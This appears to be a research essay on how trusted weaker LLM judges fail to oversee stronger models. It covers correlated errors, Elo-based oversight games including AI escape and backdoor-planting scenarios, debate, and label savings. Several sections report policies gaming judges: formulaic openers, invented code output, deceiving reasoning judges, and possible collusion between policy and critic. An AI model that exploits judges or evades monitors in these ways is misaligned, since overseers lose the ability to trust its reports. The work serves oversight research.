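A judge is little use against errors it would make itself. In the simplest case, the judge solves a multiple-choice question and accepts only answers that match its own. If there are three options and the judge chooses a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. If the policy's wrong answers are split randomly between the two wrong options, the judge also accepts half of them. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges scored below 50% on their hardest text-reasoning problems. The judge does even worse if both models tend to choose the same wrong option.

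Measuring how alike two models' errors are takes some care, because accurate models agree a lot just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A standard measure of similarity therefore counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

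If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each option.

Nine judges then graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. So using a different model from the policy as the judge doesn't remove the bias if the two are closely related.

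Models' mistakes also seem to become more alike as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues found this, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That rate was also higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

This could slightly favour an old judge. The model that shares the most errors with the newest policy is probably another model of the same generation from the same company, which is the judge the developer would use if it didn't care about trust. An older judge makes more errors, but more of them may differ from the policy's, which would reduce the accuracy lost by using the older judge.

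The benefit is probably small, judging by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of models check the same set of claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

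The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both models accept 30% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they will both accept the same 16.6% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 25% reduces it to 13.0%, so a modest gain in accuracy reduces shared errors more than a substantial drop in correlation does.

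Those two correlations were measured across 15 open models. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, and found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The rate of shared errors was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's own answers, which they didn't test.

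Other work is more favourable to mixing families. *Beyond Solving* tested 37 models on 9 benchmarks and, according to Zhou and colleagues, found that judges from a different family were particularly effective. Most developers would have trouble using this result, because verifying a rival's model without access to its training is harder than verifying their own. Adding more judges also helps less than one might hope. Gorbett's group cites a 2026 result in which a panel of nine frontier judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

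### Policies that train against the judge

None of these experiments trained the policy on rewards from the judge. A developer that uses a trusted judge to train its newest model is in a worse position, because training removes the errors the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses.

Suppose a policy makes two kinds of error equally often. The judge catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so it catches half of all errors. If training then removes nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second, the judge catches only about 17% of the errors that remain:

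(0.1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.17

The policy makes fewer errors than before, but the detection rate has fallen by two-thirds with no change in the capability gap. This doesn't require the policy to be dishonest. The policy can also get worse while its scores improve if the judge rewards the second kind of error and training makes it more common, as happened with the frozen reward models in Leike's Atari experiments.

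The measured figures are therefore probably too optimistic for a judge used in training. They may be too pessimistic in another respect, since most of the judges were small open models from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models among them performed better. It is unclear which effect is larger. Nearly all the problems had checkable answers, and even the competition proofs had official solutions for the graders to consult. Research proposals have neither, and a developer could watch its judge approve them for months without learning what share of errors it catches. The games that Engels and colleagues used to rate overseers at least include a model trying to get past the judge.

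## Modelling oversight success with Elo ratings

Engels and colleagues used the results of their oversight games to predict how often a weaker model would successfully oversee a stronger one. Their work is the closest thing yet to a formula for how much a capability gap reduces oversight success.

### From game results to win probabilities

Each game sets an overseer against an evader. (The paper calls them the Guard and the Houdini.) The experimenters tried up to 14 language models in both roles and recorded how often each overseer beat each evader. They then gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, choosing the numbers that best fitted the results under the standard formula from chess:

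chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same Elo rating as the evader has a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to 24% if the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to 9% if it is rated 400 points lower.

The next step is to link skill at the game to general capability. As a measure of capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They expected the link to have three parts. Below some level of capability a model can't really play, so getting a little smarter doesn't help. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line. At the top the line goes flat again, because the model already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two plateaus:

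rating in the game = rating on the low plateau + slope × (capability − capability where the rise begins)

They tested the predicted curve on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy. Players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the models' ratings followed the curve, with some scatter among the weaker models.

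The slope matters because it can differ between the two roles. Suppose the overseer and the evader start with equal ratings, and the overseer's slope is 0.5 while the evader's is 1. If both models then gain 100 points of capability, the overseer's rating rises by 50 and the evader's by 100. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 43%, although the capability gap hasn't changed. So oversight could become less likely to succeed even if a developer keeps its trusted judge a constant distance behind the frontier.

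### The four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as the overseers and try to work out, by discussion and voting, which player is secretly their enemy. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden flaw in a program and another model reviews it. In the role-play Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

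| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Evader's rating as capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

These are best-case success rates, because they assume that the developer splits the gap into the best possible number of steps, as explained below. The rate for debate also looks better than it is, because a judge that guesses at random picks the right side about half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. A rate of 51.7% in debate is therefore barely better than guessing.

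The slopes for Backdoor Code look the most worrying, since extra capability helps the evader much more than the overseer. But the overseers start with a large advantage, and even the strongest evaders win barely half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked but no better at hiding it, so the steep slope may mostly measure programming skill.

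The Debate result depends on the questions. The main experiment used questions that invite common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar slopes, but on a fourth, neither role improved much with capability. Each set had only 20 questions. The Wargames slope is also uncertain. In an earlier summary, Engels and colleagues said the evaders improved with capability, though more slowly than the overseers, but the final paper reports that the evaders' performance was mostly flat.

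A bigger problem is that the success rates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The models in the experiment had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points.

### Splitting a gap into steps

For nested oversight, Engels and colleagues assume that all the steps from one trusted model to the next are the same size and that every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success together. If both slopes are 1, D is the total gap in Elo points, and A is the overseer's advantage over an evader of equal capability, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability:

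[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]^n

The table applies this to a 400-point gap, first for an even game (A = 0) and then for one that strongly favours the overseer (A = 400).

| Steps | Even game, each step | Even game, whole chain | Overseer favoured, each step | Overseer favoured, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% | 82% | 56% |
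| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps are easier, but a chain of them can fail at more points. In the even game, each step has at most a 50% chance of success, however small it is, so every extra step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. In the overseer-favoured game, two steps work best. With more, the added risk of a failure somewhere in the chain outweighs the benefit of making each step easier.

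Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best in an even game with slopes of 1, and their simulations suggest the same for games that favour the evader. When the game is extremely favourable to the overseer, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, which is about nine for a gap D of 1,500 points.

In the estimates for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, evaders improve faster than overseers, so two steps are best only for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for smaller and larger gaps. Nested oversight therefore can't make up for a judge that is bad at the task to begin with.

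### The time a chain takes

The calculation below, which isn't in the paper, adds the time that each step takes.

Suppose each step takes the verification time V and ends when the developer accepts the overseen model as trusted. Each step needs the overseer that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence, and a chain of n steps takes n × V. If V is nine months, two steps take 18 months and three take 27. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, it moves 21 points during two steps and 31.5 during three.

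This delay can easily cancel the benefit of splitting the gap. In the overseer-favoured game, two steps raised the chance of success from 50% to 58%, but the second step can't start until the developer has verified the intermediate model. If the frontier gains 94 Elo points during that time, the gap grows to 494 points, and two equal steps across it succeed 50% of the time. If it gains 200 points, the success rate falls to 41%, and the developer would have done better to oversee the frontier model directly at the start.

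The developer could instead stick with its original target and keep the 58%. But then the target has no trusted overseer while the developer verifies the intermediate model, and by the end of the chain the target is no longer the frontier model.

Over the long run, a chain keeps up with the frontier only if each step covers at least the distance the frontier moves during one verification. That distance is g × V, or 10.5 index points in the running example. A chain with smaller steps falls steadily further behind, as does a single verification team that takes every model in turn. If the overseer can't manage a step that large, the developer has to verify faster or slow the frontier down.

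The developer can verify several models at once only if it can establish trust without relying on the previous trusted model, for example by inspecting a model's internals. In that case, it doesn't need a chain in which each trusted model verifies the next.

### Keeping control over repeated rounds

A developer has to oversee one new model after another, and Engels and colleagues give a formula for this too. If p is the chance that oversight fails in any one round, τ is the time between rounds, and a single failure means losing control for good, then:

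chance of keeping control until time t = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each round has a 10% chance of failure and there is a round every three months, the chance of getting through all 12 rounds in three years is 28%. The chance of having had no failures falls to 50% after about 20 months. At the failure rate estimated for Debate, 48.3%, it falls to 50% after about one round.

Spacing the rounds out doesn't necessarily help. There are fewer chances to fail, but the frontier moves further between rounds, so p goes up.

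The formula is too pessimistic for ordinary judging, because a wrong verdict on one answer is rarely a permanent disaster and a later check may catch it. It better fits the mistake of accepting a dishonest model as a trusted judge, because that model would then help decide which models to trust next. Even there, the games measure what happens when the evader is trying to evade. If only one model in five would try, a 10% failure rate becomes 2%, and the chance of getting through three years rises to 78%. But the formula also holds p constant, which is optimistic if the gap is widening.

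### What an Arena rating measures

The whole model depends on Arena ratings as a measure of capability. Engels and colleagues call the measure reasonable but imperfect, and it looks considerably worse now than it did in early 2025, when the experiments took place.

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Arena text ranking with 1507 points, 凤凰网 reported. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 and the new Claude Fable 5.1 had 1504. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 as released in February and Fable 5 in June, so the model released four months later scored only two points higher, which is less than the margin of error. By this measure, a developer that used Opus 4.6 to judge Fable 5.1 would have had no capability gap.

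This is probably because Arena voters choose the answer they prefer. Once two models both answer everyday questions well, votes can't separate them, even if only one could design a good experiment. Arena's scale is also narrow compared with the gap in the headline estimates. On Arena's own list, Fable 5 was only 232 points above a small Mistral model from January 2025. A 400-point gap would be far larger than any plausible verification lag would produce.

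Elo points therefore can't be sensibly converted into index points, so the paper's percentages can't be applied directly to a judge that is 10.5 index points behind. The structure of the model still applies: the two slopes, the overseer's starting advantage, and the penalty for chaining steps together.

The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful, and it could make the estimated chance of success too low or too high. If two steps each have a 76% chance of success, both succeed 58% of the time when they are independent and 76% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. But an overseer could pass on its blind spots to the models it helps approve, which would make later steps harder than the fitted lines imply.

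No one seems to have published a replication of the four games with newer models. Later work has concentrated on Debate, the game with the most encouraging slopes.

### Weak judges of debates

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. The idea is that a judge who can't assess an answer unaided may still be able to follow an argument about it between two stronger models, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

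Early results with language models were promising but narrow. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate when a single, stronger model argued for one side. But the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit came from quoting it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine sets of questions, most of which had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy, a weak baseline in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. On text questions without hidden information, debate gave a small benefit or none compared with letting the judge answer alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than without one. A trusted judge that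 falls far enough behind may therefore become unable to benefit from help, as well as unable to judge answers alone.

Later experiments support this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged. In one pairing, unusually close to the situation of a trusted judge, Claude Opus 4.5 judged its successor, Opus 4.6, on logic puzzles. Opus 4.6 solved about 61% of the puzzles and Opus 4.5 about 29%. Adding the critic raised the judge's balanced accuracy by 13 percentage points over judging from the proposer's side alone.

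Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It helped mainly by catching more wrong answers. A single critique worked about as well as several rounds of argument and would use less compute.

The June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics. Debate then improved balanced accuracy in five of eight combinations of models and subject, compared with a judge that had heard the proposer defend its answer. Such a defence can mislead a judge. Compared with a judge that saw only the answer, debate had a clear advantage in just four of the eight. Judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong, so some of them were probably following the critic more than checking it. This is a serious weakness in a trusted judge, because the critic is an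 untrusted model.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges that started without an assigned opinion, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The comparison with humans is not quite fair, because the AI judges already answered most questions correctly before the debate and had less room to improve.

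A format other than debate might suit very weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from a single pair of models, but they suggest that a developer should choose the format based on how far behind its judge is.

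### Opponents that learn from the judge

The evaders in the four games were ordinary models instructed to evade. They weren't trained to do it, partly because outside researchers can't retrain most commercial models. By contrast, a frontier policy that trains on a judge's verdicts gets thousands of chances to learn what the judge will accept.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They consider it natural to train each new generation of models with a judge from the previous one. When the model trained alone against the judge, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to get wrong answers accepted. A weaker version of the judge failed sooner.

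In Elo terms, the policy's rating as an evader rose during training even though the judge model stayed the same. The slopes Engels and colleagues measured can't include this effect, so they probably understate how well a trained evader would do.

The same experiment also suggests that a model instructed to act as an adversary is a poor substitute for a real one. When the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers, training with rewards soon overrode the instruction and the policy went back to solving the problems. A model with a hidden goal of its own might be harder to correct.

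Adding a critic, a second copy of the policy that trained to find faults in each answer, helped a good deal. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. With the weaker judge, an extra round in which the policy replied to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. But the critic learned to manipulate the judge too, and the method worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The limit may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

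In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a model trained hard enough will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Debate might prevent it, but only while both sides are trying to win. If the policy and its critic are already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge. A developer that needs a trusted judge can't rule this out, because both are copies of the newest model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore recommend starting debate training early, before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

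## Points at which a weak judge becomes unusable

The accuracy below which a judge becomes unusable depends on what a developer uses it for. The developer may discard the answers the judge rejects, use its verdicts to estimate how often a policy is right, or train the policy on them. A judge that falls behind can become dangerous to train against while it is still a passable filter, and its verdicts can remain somewhat informative long after they have stopped saving much human work.

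This section's example extends the earlier filtering calculation, in which one judge from the experiment by Zhou and colleagues rejected 68% of a weaker policy's wrong answers and 17% of a stronger one's. The remaining figures are assumptions. The weaker policy is right 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. For the stronger policy, these figures are 80% and 95%.

### Verdicts that carry no information

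A verdict is worthless if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it accepts correct ones. That happens when:

acceptance rate + error-detection rate = 1

Youden's J is the share of correct answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a worthless one, and J = 0 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 50%. A judge that accepts everything has a J of 0 (1 + 0 − 1), and so does one that accepts 70% of all answers at random (0.7 + 0.3 − 1).

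In the example, J is 0.58 for the weaker policy and 0.12 for the stronger one. The judge's verdicts still carry some information about whether the stronger policy's answers are correct, but the margin depends on the assumed acceptance rate for correct answers. If the judge accepted only 83% of them, J would be zero.

A developer can find out whether its judge is still usable only by labelling some answers. To measure a J of 0.12 with a 95% margin of error of at most 0.12, it needs about 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. A policy that is right 80% of the time produces 50 wrong answers in about 250 attempts, but one that is right 98% of the time needs about 2,500. A developer with a better policy therefore has to label more answers to learn that its judge has stopped working.

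J can also be negative, as it was for some judges on the hardest reasoning problems in the same experiment. The developer could then in principle get a useful judge by reversing every verdict, but would need enough labels to be sure of the sign, and the sign may differ between easy and hard problems. J can average well above zero across all problems and still be zero on exactly those that only the newest policy can attempt.

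### Filtering that barely helps

Long before J reaches zero, filtering can stop being worth the trouble. If b is the share of the policy's answers that are correct, a the acceptance rate and d the error-detection rate, then:

share correct among accepted answers = ba / (ba + (1 − b)(1 − d))

Equivalently, accepting an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by a / (1 − d). This factor is 2.8 for the weaker policy and 1.14 for the stronger one.

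| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 50% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Correct among accepted answers | 74% | 82% |
| Correct among rejected answers | 13% | 54% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against using the judge. Out of 1,000 answers from the stronger policy, the judge rejects 74, and most of those rejections are mistakes because 40 of the answers are correct and only 34 are wrong. Its plain accuracy is 79.4%, slightly below the 80% the developer would get by accepting every answer.

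Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For the stronger policy, it is worth using if letting a wrong answer through is at least 1.2 times as bad as throwing away a correct one (40/34). For the weaker policy, a ratio of 0.15 is enough. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, the developer should probably keep even the poor filter, as long as nobody relies on it. That filter still lets through 166 of the 200 wrong answers.

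Keeping only the answers that several weak judges all accept helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges share many of their errors. With independent errors, each extra judge would multiply the odds that a kept answer is correct by another 1.14. Twelve judges would then raise the share of correct answers from 80% to 95%, though they would also discard 46% of the correct answers. But in the result mentioned earlier, nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, and two independent judges would raise the share only to 84%.

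Letting a single judge reason before it decides may help more. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the preferences of a much larger model. An 8-billion-parameter judge that picked the better of two answers agreed with the larger model 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it, so reasoning removed about half of the disagreements. If reasoning also halved both the missed errors and the wrongful rejections of the judge in the example, filtering would raise the stronger policy from 80% to 90%.

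That is optimistic, because the reasoning judges that Zhou and colleagues tested also caught fewer errors as policies improved. Longer reasoning also brings diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues had judges score single answers, agreement with the larger model rose from 79.9 to 86.0 (where 100 is perfect) as average reasoning grew from 43 to 200 tokens, or word fragments. It rose only to 89.3 when reasoning grew almost fivefold more, to 982 tokens.

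A developer that trusts a judge because it is too weak to scheme also has to test whether it is still too weak with the longer reasoning switched on.

### Little saving in human labels

Many developers want a judge mainly to avoid paying experts. They don't need every verdict to be right if they can estimate from the verdicts how often the policy is right, and statistics offers a way to do this even with a biased judge. The developer labels a random sample of answers, measures how far the judge's verdicts are off on average, and corrects for it:

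estimate = average verdict on unlabelled answers + average of (true label − verdict) on labelled answers

In the example, the judge accepts 92.6% of the stronger policy's answers. In a large labelled sample, the true share of correct answers would be 12.6 points lower than the judge's figure, so the corrected estimate would be 80%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy, and only more labels reduce that noise.

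Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many true labels a developer can save by also using a judge's verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, each label used with the judge is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without it, even when verdicts are unlimited. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the policy it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels the developer needs.

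The theorem assumes that verdicts and labels are both yes or no, although Dorner and colleagues also proved a version for judges that give probabilities. It also assumes that the developer picks the answers to label at random, uses a method that is right on average, and doesn't model which questions the judge finds hard.

The formal proof writes ρ² in terms of the judge's accuracy, the policy's accuracy and the error-detection rate, and finds its largest possible value. For example, suppose a policy gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge is also right on 950 verdicts. The judge's 50 mistakes do the least harm if they are all rejections of correct answers, so that it still catches all 50 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then certainly correct, but a rejected one has only a 50% chance of being correct.

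Before the judge graded anything, the variance of the true labels, which measures the developer's uncertainty, was 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 47.5. Afterwards, only the 100 rejected answers were uncertain, and their variance was 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. The judge removed slightly less than half of the uncertainty, so each true label was worth 47.5 / 25 = 1.9 labels without the judge. For a policy with accuracy b, this value is at most 2b, which approaches 2 as b approaches 1.

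Real judges' errors are not distributed so favorably. In the example, ρ² is about 0.03 for the stronger policy, so the judge saves about 3% of the labels, compared with 35% for the weaker policy. Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with leading models of 2024 as judges. Each label used with a judge was worth less than two labels used alone, and often much less, except when the models judged Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker than any of them. In earlier work that they reviewed, correction rarely made labels worth more than 1.5 times as much.

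#### Why an old judge gets there early

The theorem applies to any judge that is no more accurate at judging than the policy is at the task, which can include good judges. Where judging is about as hard as doing the task, it applies to every judge weaker than the policy, even one only a month behind it.

A judge is no more accurate than the policy exactly when it rejects at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. This happens easily with a strong policy, which leaves few wrong answers to catch. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and detects 68% of errors however strong the policy gets, it is no more accurate than the policy once the policy is right about 93% of the time. If the judge detects only 17% of errors, that threshold falls to about 77%.

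Ranking several frontier models is harder still. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 60 of those answers are right. One policy gets the same 60 right and 10 more, and a better policy gets the same 60 right and 20 more. The judge agrees with the first policy on 90 questions and with the better one on only 80, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens when the policies are right on every question the judge gets right. Under that condition, using the judge makes each true label worth at most 1.125 labels, which reduces the number of labels needed by at most 11%. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Llama-3-70B provided the answer key for the ten best models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled.

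The limit doesn't apply where checking is easier than solving. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the policy's errors, the limit on a label's value rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many errors as the policy could make each label worth up to four labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it worth up to twenty. The limit also doesn't apply to tasks the policy usually fails, such as the competition proofs described earlier, because any judge that is right more than half the time is more accurate than the policy.

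#### Correcting with known error rates

If the developer already knows the judge's error rates, it can turn the share of rejected answers directly into an estimate of the policy's errors:

share of wrong answers = (share rejected − (1 − a)) / (a + d − 1)

The judge rejects 7.4% of the stronger policy's answers, which gives an estimated error rate of (0.074 − 0.05) / 0.12 = 20%, which is correct. But the formula divides by J, so small mistakes matter more as the judge gets worse. If the developer believed the judge accepted 94% of correct answers when it really accepted 95%, it would estimate that 13% of the stronger policy's answers were wrong instead of 20%. The same one-point mistake would change the estimate for the weaker policy only from 50% to 49%.

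The developer can't reuse error rates measured on an older policy. If it applied the weaker policy's rates of 0.90 and 0.68 to the stronger policy, the formula would give an error rate of −4.5%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a smaller change in the rates between policies could produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this sensitivity by estimating the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and by ruling out error rates that are implausible given the labelled sample. Their method is slightly biased but less noisy, so the theorem about unbiased methods doesn't cover it. It cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates the rates separately for answers the judge is more and less confident about cut it by up to about 30%. If that error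 is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% cut is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels, as is usual at the frontier.

This shifts the point at which a judge stops reducing the number of labels needed, but by less than an order of magnitude. It also corrects only the average, so the developer gets a more precise estimate of the share of wrong answers, such as 20%, but doesn't learn which answers are wrong.

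### Training that makes the policy worse

All these limits assume the policy's answers are fixed, but a policy trained on the judge's verdicts shifts towards the errors the judge misses.

The classic study of this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), examined learned reward models. Training against such a model first improves the policy and then makes it worse, even though the reward keeps rising. According to the summary in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the curve of this rise and fall changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models held up better. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

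#### Random and systematic errors

Youden's J would settle the matter if judges made their errors at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which the policy produces several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. If p is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, then:

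rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero, drift in frequency if it is zero, and come to dominate if it is below zero. When researchers added random errors to the grading of a small model's Python programs, the model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In this model, a poor judge only makes training take longer, and the final policy is just as good. According to the formula for the late stage of training, a judge with the stronger policy's rates would need about three and a half times as many steps as one with the weaker policy's rates to reach the same low share of errors.

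Real judges make systematic errors, however, and a policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding chosen faults to a perfect checker and using it to train two small models on sums of decimals. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. So did a fault that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

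Faults that made the checker accept wrong answers were much worse. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write code with an invented output, and their true accuracy fell to almost zero.

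The initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen. In one comparison, a fault with a higher error rate led only to a plateau, while a less frequent but lopsided version of the same fault led to collapse. A developer therefore can't tell whether training will go wrong by measuring its judge's error rates beforehand, and a positive J, though necessary, is far from sufficient.

#### Real judges under pressure

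Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics problems against frozen judges that saw no reference answers. In one typical pairing of policy and judge, the judge accepted 27% of wrong answers at the start of training and 86% by the end. Its final J could be no higher than 0.14, even if it accepted every correct answer. The wrong answers that fooled the judges were coherent. The strongest of the fooled judges accepted a solution with sound reasoning that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

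None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge produced a detectable gain in accuracy on new problems. In the worst pairing, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training on the true answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points but had no clear effect on the smaller one. These judges may have been unusable from the first step of training.

Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy they graded, so a judge can fail under training before it has fallen behind at all. Wang also compared pairings to see whether the gap between judge and policy determined how soon the judge failed. A judge six times its policy's size failed three and a half times sooner than a better judge five times its policy's size, so the judge's own quality seemed to matter more than the gap. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families also differed widely.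 Training the smaller policy against them led them to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the kind of wrong answers they would once have rejected.

Twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. The judges also gave one-word verdicts with no reasoning, which probably made them easier to fool. The larger judge that Kenton and colleagues used did reason, and it stayed reliable long enough for the policy to improve first. With a judge like that, the developer needs to know when to stop training, and only ground-truth labels reveal that accuracy has begun to fall. Wang's 200 test problems gave a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline.

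Some remedies that help with filtering do little here. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from the same judge for every answer, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge. Averaging removes random errors, which were not the main danger. The policy exploited the judge even sooner when the judge was asked to compare two answers, although comparison had made judges more robust in the retraining experiment described earlier.

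A second judge from another model family looks more promising. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. It accepted few of the answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, and up to about a third of those that had fooled the stronger ones. But the policies had never trained against the Llama judge. If a developer added it to the reward, the policy would start learning to exploit its errors too. It would be more useful if kept out of training and used to detect when the policy is fooling the training judge.

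More reasoning by the judge delays the failure but can also hide it. Liu and colleagues trained policies to follow general instructions, then graded the results with the larger model that their judges imitated. Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended up with nearly perfect scores from that judge and poor scores from the larger model. Using a bigger judge only delayed this. Policies trained against reasoning judges also scored well with the larger model, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful policy had learned to deceive judges instead of doing the tasks. Its answers also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a Gemini model when judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

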